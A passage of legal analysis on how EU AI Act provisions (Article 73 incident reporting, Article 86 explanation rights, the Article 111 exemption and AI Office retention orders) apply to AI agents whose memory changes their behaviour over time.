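Article 73 comes closest to requiring attribution. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with the AI system or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*. The link is to the system as a whole, so the provider can report before it knows whether the weights, scaffold or memory was responsible. It must then investigate. Until it has informed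 the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Clearing the agent's memory would probably count as such a change unless the provider had saved a complete copy first.

The European Commission has issued draft guidance and a reporting template for these incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the July amendment, reports that the final guidance had still not appeared.

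Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. An employer might have to explain that an agent ranked the applicants and a manager chose from the top five, but would not have to explain that the agent ranked one applicant low because of a note from an earlier recruitment round.

Mahale treats Articles 73 and 86 as already in force. The amendment leaves their dates unchanged but postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear how far either article binds anyone before December 2027. The amended Article 111 also exempts most high-risk systems that are on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing the model might count as such a change, but months of accumulated notes probably would not, even if they changed the agent's behaviour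 just as much.

The amendment does give the EU's AI Office one stronger power over records. The Office can order a company to retain all the data it considers necessary to assess the compliance of systems under its supervision, which include many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The order can preserve snapshots that exist when it arrives, but it cannot recover a memory store that the agent has already overwritten.
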